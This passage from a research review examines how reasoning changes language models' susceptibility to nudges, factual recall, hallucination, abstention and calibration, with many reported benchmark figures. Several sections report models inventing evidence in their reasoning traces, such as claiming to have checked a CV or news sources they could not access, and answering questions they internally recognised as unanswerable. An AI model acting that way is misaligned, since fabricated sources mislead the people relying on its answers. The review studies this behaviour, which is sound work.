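| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents less likely to accept the default and slightly more likely to follow the label, but the effects varied widely between models. With reasoning on, agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the nudge no longer affected them. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%.

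Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences affect an agent but doesn't make it more robust. That fairly describes the agents' choices, but following a label that reports high customer satisfaction isn't clearly a mistake. Such a label is some evidence of a product's quality, at least if the shop is honest, while being the default option is no evidence of it. An agent that gives more weight to the label and less to the default might be reasoning well. To show that reasoning makes agents more gullible, researchers would need to use labels that the agents have good reason to distrust.

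### Playing someone who gets it wrong

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead and colleagues found that models gave more lure answers with thinking switched on. The researchers posed eight reflection problems to 150 simulated people, collecting 1,200 answers under each setting.

| Model | Lures with thinking on | Lures with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
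| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first two rows don't prove that thinking causes intuitive errors, because the models were imitating people. Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human participants, and the study tested how well the models do this. Each prompt described a person's age, background and personality, and gave a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. The model had to answer as that person would.

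One well-known problem of this kind asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, but the correct answer is none, because a hole is empty. For a model playing someone who rarely reflects, 27 is the more faithful answer. To give it on purpose, the model has to work out which mistake such a person would make, and it may do that better with room to think. If so, switching thinking off would remove the imitation and leave the model's own answer, which is usually correct.

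The study didn't test this explanation directly, but two of its results support it. In the larger runs that produced lures, the lures became much less common as the assigned level of reflection rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no lures in its standard runs at any assigned level, but it gave them in 10.2% of its answers when the researchers added that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role performance.

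Thinking made two models' answers less accurate, probably because it made the models better at imitating people rather than less truthful, though they still weren't very good at it. Real people often fall for one trap and spot the next, so 73% of them got two or three out of four questions right on the published test. Only 20% of the people simulated by Claude Sonnet 5 did so, because most of the others got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

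### What a shared error can show

The same wrong answer can therefore come from a model that answers at once, one that reasons badly, or one that could answer correctly but is role-playing. Hagendorff and colleagues note that the cause is also ambiguous when people give the intuitive wrong answer, since deliberation can go wrong too. They add that they don't mean to equate AI with human cognition, and that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways.

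Kosinski, one of the three, is more willing to compare models with people. In an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), he asked why people treat a behaviour as a sign of understanding in a person but look for another explanation when a model does the same. The question is reasonable, since we judge other people's minds largely by what they do, but the comparison has to cover more than one behaviour, and the resemblance is patchy across a wider range of tasks. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made human-like errors when judging how common certain words are, but mostly did better than people on a logic task in which people tend to look for confirming evidence.

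Models can also resemble people on one part of a task but not another. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models written versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human results. In one test, the participant sees a series of letters and must say whether each matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures that match one at a nearby position instead, which can cause errors of memory rather than reasoning. Like people, models wrongly reported a match more often for these lures than for other letters.

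That difference alone doesn't show that the models' memory works like ours. The models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that matched nothing relevant, while people did so for 7%, even though the models could still see all the earlier letters and people had to remember them.

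## Factual recall with reasoning switched on or off

Recalling the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the American National Inventors Hall of Fame requires no calculation. Reasoning can't supply that year if a model's weights lack it, though it might make a stored year easier to retrieve. When models answer such questions without a search tool or documents, they usually get more right with reasoning switched on.

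Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested factual recall with reasoning on and off, using quiz questions (TriviaQA) and questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions). They switched reasoning off by making the model start from an empty reasoning trace. They included competition mathematics (MATH) for comparison.

| Model | Reasoning | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
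|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Off | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | On | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Off | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | On | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Off | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |

Turning reasoning on raised the two larger models' scores by about 14 percentage points on quiz questions and 5 or 6 on the Google questions. The smallest model gained less than one point on each set. It may store few facts for reasoning to retrieve, but its mathematics score didn't improve either, which suggests that it was reasoning in its visible answer when its reasoning trace was empty. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* describes the same problem in Qwen3-8B, which wrote about 4,000 tokens per AIME problem with thinking supposedly off. If "off" still includes some reasoning,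 these comparisons understate what reasoning adds.

The table counts only right answers. It doesn't show whether the models gave fewer wrong answers or simply abstained less often.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked whether reasoning also produces right answers that a model would otherwise almost never give. They tested three hybrid models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off.

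The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions puts names into fixed templates. The researchers chose four of these templates: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and whom someone married. All four have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

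The models answered each question 100 times. The researchers then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are right. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@100 is 100%.

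Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, often by more when k was high. In some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models recall answers they effectively could not recall without it.

But pass@k counts a question as correct if any of the k attempts is right, no matter how many are wrong. In the example, someone who asked the question once would get a wrong answer 19 times out of 20, despite the perfect pass@100. Luck can also produce high scores. A model that picked at random from 50 plausible years would have an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Reasoning might therefore raise pass@100 just by making the model's guesses more varied. This is less of a concern for the EntityQuestions templates, and accuracy on a single attempt also rose.

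Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to explain the gains. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the ones labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than the rest. But there were few of those, so their estimates are imprecise.

### A trace with nothing in it

Perhaps only the extra passes through the network before the answer matter, not what the model writes during them. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer. To test it, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there.

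| Gemini-2.5-Flash, accuracy on one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Some of this improvement might come from the reasoning mode itself, if developers trained the model mostly in that mode. To check this, the researchers tried a trace with a single "Let me think.", which keeps the mode but removes nearly all the extra tokens. It helped less than the repeated version, so the length of the trace made a difference.

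On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens, then shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler never fully matched real reasoning on pass@k.

The question about Pennington comes from this experiment. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019 instead of the correct year, 2018. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, even though its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered correctly after the repeated filler, but incorrectly after the single sentence. Because the two answers are only a year apart, the result on this one question could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

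Other experiments with filler had different results. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Adding dots or a counting sequence before the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. They could also read recalled facts from the network's internal state at the filler tokens. But these questions require addition as well as recall, and the filler may have helped with the addition. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question that combined two facts, its internal state typically contained both facts but not their total.

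By contrast, *Think Fast* (2026) reports almost no benefit from filler when frontier models answered a range of benchmarks without reasoning. The effect may depend on the model and the task, or on whether the filler replaces a reasoning trace, as it did for Gemini.

### Facts that bring other facts to mind

Gemini's traces for these questions mostly listed possible answers, related facts and plans for a search, and rarely contained logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that writing down related facts makes the correct answer easier for the model to retrieve. They call this factual priming, by analogy with people, who recall a concept more easily after thinking of a related one.

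1. A language model extracts the facts from a trace.
2. It removes facts that only repeat the question. It also removes any that identify the correct answer, or the answer Gemini gave, as the answer to the question.
3. Gemini answers the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt.
4. For comparison, Gemini answers with a meaningless sentence in the prompt, repeated to the same length as the facts.

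The facts helped far more than the filler and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. They worked even better when reasoning was on and they replaced the reasoning trace. On EntityQuestions, this replacement matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, Gemini answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Gemini the other facts with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This case is unusually favourable because a model given the first nine kings in order does not have to count and only has to name the next one, whereas a book's author seldom comes at the end of such a sequence.

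The second step of the test could leave the answer in the list if the trace also mentioned it in another context. Gekhman and colleagues tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but was still considerably larger than with filler, so leaked answers don't explain all of it.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write facts that would help an unchanged copy answer questions. Both copies also received some retrieved facts with the answer removed. On TriviaQA, the added facts raised the unchanged copy's accuracy from 50.9% to 59.7%, about as much as letting it reason for itself (60.1%). However, the first copy could write the answer among its facts, so this is a weaker test of priming than Gekhman and colleagues' filtered lists.

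Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to priming. That may be true of pass@k, but the content of the trace seems to have mattered less for accuracy on a single attempt than this suggests. Filler alone gave roughly three-quarters of the accuracy gain on SimpleQA-Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions. The comparison is rough because the figures for real reasoning leave out 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other, and because part of the filler's benefit came from the reasoning mode.

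### When the recalled facts are false

If true facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash use a search engine to check each fact in the reasoning traces. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that had no facts or that they couldn't verify.

On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning traces without hallucinations led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with hallucinations. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

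These figures mix easy and hard questions. If a model knows little about an obscure musician, it will tend to write false facts and also get the answer wrong, even if the false facts don't cause the wrong answer. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those where every trace led to a right answer or every trace led to a wrong one.

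For each remaining question, they plotted the share of right answers from hallucinated traces against the share from clean ones. If both kinds of trace were equally accurate, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.84, a question that the model gets right in 50% of clean traces would be right in 42% of hallucinated ones. This gap is much smaller than in the pooled figures, so question difficulty probably explains much of the original difference.

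Even the smaller gap may be an overestimate. A success rate of 50% measured from only ten traces has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. This random error in the clean-trace rates flattens the fitted line, so the slope would probably be somewhat below 1 even if false facts made no difference.

The comparison is also correlational, because the researchers didn't change any facts themselves. It keeps the question the same, but the traces can differ in other ways. For example, a model that has already chosen the wrong author may then write false facts about that author's career, so the wrong choice causes the false facts. To test whether false facts cause wrong answers, an experimenter could change one true fact in a trace to a false one and have the model answer again.

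The fact-checking adds some uncertainty. The checker was instructed to mark a claim incorrect if it found no evidence, so some obscure but true claims may have counted as false. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

They also calculated that accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions if a system answered only from traces whose facts were all correct. A system with a search engine could look up the answer directly, so this result is more useful as a guide to training. The researchers suggest rewarding models for traces that recall correct facts.

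### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how many facts models store but cannot recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A fact counts as encoded if a model can reproduce it in something like its original setting. With thinking off, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name or number. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, stops just before naming Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form it. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.

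To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers take the passage away and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two give the bassist's name and ask for the band. The model answers each question eight times. Its grade on question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of right answers and i the number of wrong ones. A fact is encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions.

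| | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6% | 4.0% |

These models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, and most of their failures came from recall rather than missing knowledge. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25–33%.)

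The definitions make this gap look wider, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the four, independently of the others, it would fail at least one 34% of the time. Real answers aren't independent, but a less demanding standard still gives a smaller gap. When GPT-5 only had to answer the two questions that follow the direction of the Wikipedia passage, it recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded. Facts from Wikipedia are also relatively prominent, and models have probably encoded fewer facts from obscure sources.

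In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without it. For facts they hadn't encoded, the paper gives the recovery rate as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Rates calculated from its breakdown by model run from about 4% to 19%, which fits the second range better. Some of these rates are based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, had failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six.

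We would expect this difference if thinking helps models retrieve stored facts. It is less likely that models work out the answers from other facts, because these questions concern single facts that seldom follow from anything else. However, the difference could also arise because an encoded fact can count as unknown when the model fails just one question out of four. Such a fact should be easier to recall correctly with thinking than one the model has never shown any sign of having encoded.

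Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But without thinking, it recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85% from the most visited. Thinking raised these recall rates by 20 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

Models also tend to do worse when a question reverses the order in which Wikipedia mentions the two names. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts on reversed questions, and thinking reduced its shortfall relative to the original order from 9 percentage points to 2. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models. Since the models could pick the right name from four options, they must have stored some connection between the two names even when they couldn't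 produce the answer unaided.

### More right answers, or more varied ones

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, which pass@k can't rule out. More variety should make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but not more likely to be right nearly every time. Thinking raised both chances in models trained to think. Less than 5% of replies were abstentions or otherwise couldn't be graded as right or wrong, so thinking must mostly have replaced wrong answers with right ones.

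The Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason and only followed an instruction to reason step by step, behaved differently. With the instruction, the three larger ones were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer. Ying and colleagues found a similar contrast on questions about single facts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B improved from 50.9% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, while Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that reasons only when asked, fell from 51.6% to 51.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on training to reason, although these models also differ in other ways.

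Most of that training uses mathematics and code, which may not teach a model how best to search its memory. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved factual recall by an average of 0.8 percentage points in models that were already reasoning. On mathematics, the same addition slightly lowered the scores of three out of four models. The gain in recall is small, but it suggests that the models weren't recalling facts as well as they could.

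They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may not have stored most of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

The training didn't make the traces look better reasoned. On TriviaQA, their average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on an "Abdul Hamid". In its trace, the trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt found that in many of the newly correct answers, the right name likewise appeared earlier in the trace, without deeper reasoning before it. The training seems to have improved the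 model's first guess at least as much as its deliberation.

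## Factual recall as reasoning gets longer

Once a model is reasoning, longer reasoning rarely helps it recall more facts. The extra reasoning often leads to more wrong answers, because the model starts answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

Zhao and colleagues, who derived the limit on what reasoning can add to a model's stored knowledge, also tested this on 14 reasoning models without search or documents. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up, such as the highest hockey stadium in India. Another 824 came from FRAMES, where the model has to combine several facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

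The researchers lengthened the reasoning in whichever way each model allowed. Six models, including GPT-5, had effort levels, and three had token budgets. For the other five, all open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two models, which could still decline to answer.

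Accuracy mostly stayed flat. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved more, by over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets had often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

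The hallucination rate changed much more.

| Model | Change in hallucination rate on SimpleQA with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

These figures are percentage points, although the paper writes them with a per cent sign. It also writes a rise from 20.1% to 41.4% as 21.3%.

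### Answering instead of declining

When accuracy is flat, any increase in wrong answers must be matched by an equal drop in abstentions. But accuracy can still be flat when many individual answers change, with some right answers turning wrong and some wrong ones turning right. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's short and long reasoning question by question.

On SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors that GPT-OSS-20B made at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The models that improved did so mostly by declining more often. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error by reasoning for longer, it abstained 93.1% of the time and only occasionally found the right answer.

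Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES was an exception. When its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became right answers. One question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model's reasoning stopped after it worked out the new birth year, 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it reached 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The extra tokens let the model finish reasoning with facts it already had.

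Scores that combine right and wrong answers can hide a change in willingness to answer. The researchers also report an F-score,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

where c, i and n are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed around 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold, even though its wrong answers increased. At low effort it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong, which gives an F-score of 53%. Turning 9 abstentions in every 100 questions into wrong answers would lower that only to 50%, though it would increase the number of wrong answers by more than half.

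The wording of the prompt mattered more than the length of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 30% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when told to abstain if unsure, and over 90% without that instruction.

Extra computation doesn't always make models more likely to guess. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question 15 times independently and took the majority answer. Accuracy again changed little for most of them, but this time every model gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because it abstained more. If a model guesses 2005 in one attempt and 2011 in the next, the guesses split the vote, whereas within a single trace the model can settle on one of them.

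### How a guess becomes an answer

One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model tried several other years before writing that the association had recognised him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled reading about the award, that his CV might list it, and that his name was on the association's list for 2005. Eventually it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

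The model had no CV or list to consult, so it invented its evidence. One invented claim in the trace, that the association named its first Fellows in 2001, ruled out the right answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. The correct answer was $3,000. The model abstained with 256 tokens, but with 512, the summary of its reasoning described finding a figure of $2 million in both CNN and The New York Times, neither of which it could read.

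Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. This also resembles De Neys's model of human deliberation, in which a plausible argument for a wrong answer can reduce a person's uncertainty enough that they stop deliberating.

As further evidence, they report that on SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B's final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort, but only 17.2% at high effort. The answer appeared earlier only relative to the length of the trace. High-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. At high effort, the model seems to have taken longer to reach its guess and then spent far longer going over it.

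The researchers didn't edit any traces, so they haven't shown that the invented details caused the confidence. A model that was going to answer 2005 anyway might have produced the details as a by-product.

### Reasoning with a search engine

If longer reasoning fails because the model lacks the facts, it should work better when the model can look them up. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each of which describes something obscure through several clues. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly rose from 71% to 87%.

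Without the search tool, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the higher setting, but its accuracy didn't change and its hallucination rate rose by over 10 points. This is good evidence that missing information was the obstacle. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of thinking harder about the search results from the effect of collecting more of them, because a model that reasons for longer can also search more.

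Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a similar gap when models had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a system that retrieved relevant evidence.

### Facts that are in the prompt

Models can also make mistakes about information in the prompt. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small worlds where a program has a record of the exact state and can grade any claim automatically. One world is a grid of rooms with objects, locked doors, fire and floods, another is a chess game, and the third is the record of a software task carried out at a command line. The questions cover things the prompt describes or implies, and for some of them the model has to recognise that the evidence is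 insufficient.

| Share of answers that were wrong | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, rooms | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rooms | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.5, command line | 13.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 20.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 13.8% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference in the rooms. On the command-line records, GPT-5.5 got most of its improvement from the lowest effort setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept improving up to the highest setting.

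Reasoning made a much larger difference on the chess questions, where medium effort cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. Some of these questions give only a long list of moves and ask, for example, how many black pieces have been captured. To answer, the model has to update the position move by move, a long sequential calculation of the kind that theorists expect a reasoning trace to help with. In the rooms, by contrast, the model can often read the answer straight from the description.

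But that can't be the whole explanation, because some questions about the rooms also require simulation, such as which tiles a flood will have covered by a given step. On the questions about cause and effect, GPT-5.5 was wrong about a quarter of the time at every reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at its highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate events. These worlds also include notice boards with false information, and models tended to trust the boards over what they had observed.

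### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, whether or not the model knows it, but some questions leave out information needed to answer them. For example, someone might write that a vet has prescribed their dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model can't work out the dose from what it knows, so a good reply asks for the weight.

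*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

Two open reasoning models, s1.1 and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama, abstained from answering 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually excel. When researchers deleted the information needed to solve a problem, the models often made up the missing numbers and solved the problem with those.

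Longer reasoning didn't fix this. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable mathematics problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The DeepSeek model behaved the same way, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort settings.

The traces contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. So the models seem to detect the difficulty at least some of the time and answer anyway.

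Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models worse at abstaining, because it rewards definite answers and gives little practice in withholding one. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that used this kind of reward. An instruction describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

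The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones have a similar weakness. On the command-line records in *HalluWorld*, some questions tested whether the model recognised the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.5 at medium effort was wrong on 23.1% of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36.5%. GPT-5.5 was wrong on less than 3% of every other kind of question.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention, because GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on these questions at three of its four effort levels than it did without reasoning. But there were only about 105 such questions, so these differences amount to two to four answers, and GPT-5.5 did better at the fourth level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better at every level than without reasoning. These results are better evidence that the problem persists with reasoning than that reasoning causes it.

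### Stated confidence

A model that answers too readily would do less harm if it also gave an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

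Studies of whether reasoning reduces this error disagree. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published figures for two of the six models are identical throughout, probably by mistake, so 27 of 30 is a safer count.)

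Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was right 72.7% of the time, close to the ordinary version's 71.8%, but its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence groups.

Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration improved steadily as a trace went on. In one example, a model correctly identified the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes from the start. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles, then rose again as it rejected him. When the researchers removed this kind of exploration from the traces, calibration got significantly worse.

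Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found less favourable results when they tested reasoning models at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. The models often stated over 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident as they reasoned longer, especially on questions they got wrong. Lacombe and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets led to more overconfidence on the climate and health statements.

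Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies asked different questions. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, whereas Mei's and Lacombe's groups compared more reasoning with less. Some checking of alternatives may improve a model's estimate of its own reliability, but extensive checking may become self-reassurance, as in the Mylopoulos trace. In both the Cleisthenes and Mylopoulos examples, the model became more confident as it listed supporting details, but the details were true only in the Cleisthenes example.

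In a partial exception to this pattern, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer reasoning makes models less overconfident on tasks with many valid solutions. Extra reasoning can still help on these tasks because it lets a model find more of the solutions.

Having a model review its own work gives inconsistent results too. Mei and colleagues showed models their own reasoning traces, asked them to look for flaws, and then asked how confident they were in their original answers. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

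### Why the first few hundred tokens matter most

These results may seem to conflict with the gains from switching reasoning on. Zhao and colleagues also compared brief reasoning with no reasoning on the same questions. Their SimpleQA results are below, with the abstention rate calculated from the other two figures.

| Model, reasoning off → on | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
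| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. At high effort, it used more than eight times as many, gained little further accuracy, and answered about 24% of the questions wrong, roughly the same as with no reasoning. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers changed similarly, falling from 82% to 41% with a little reasoning and then rising above 55% with a lot.

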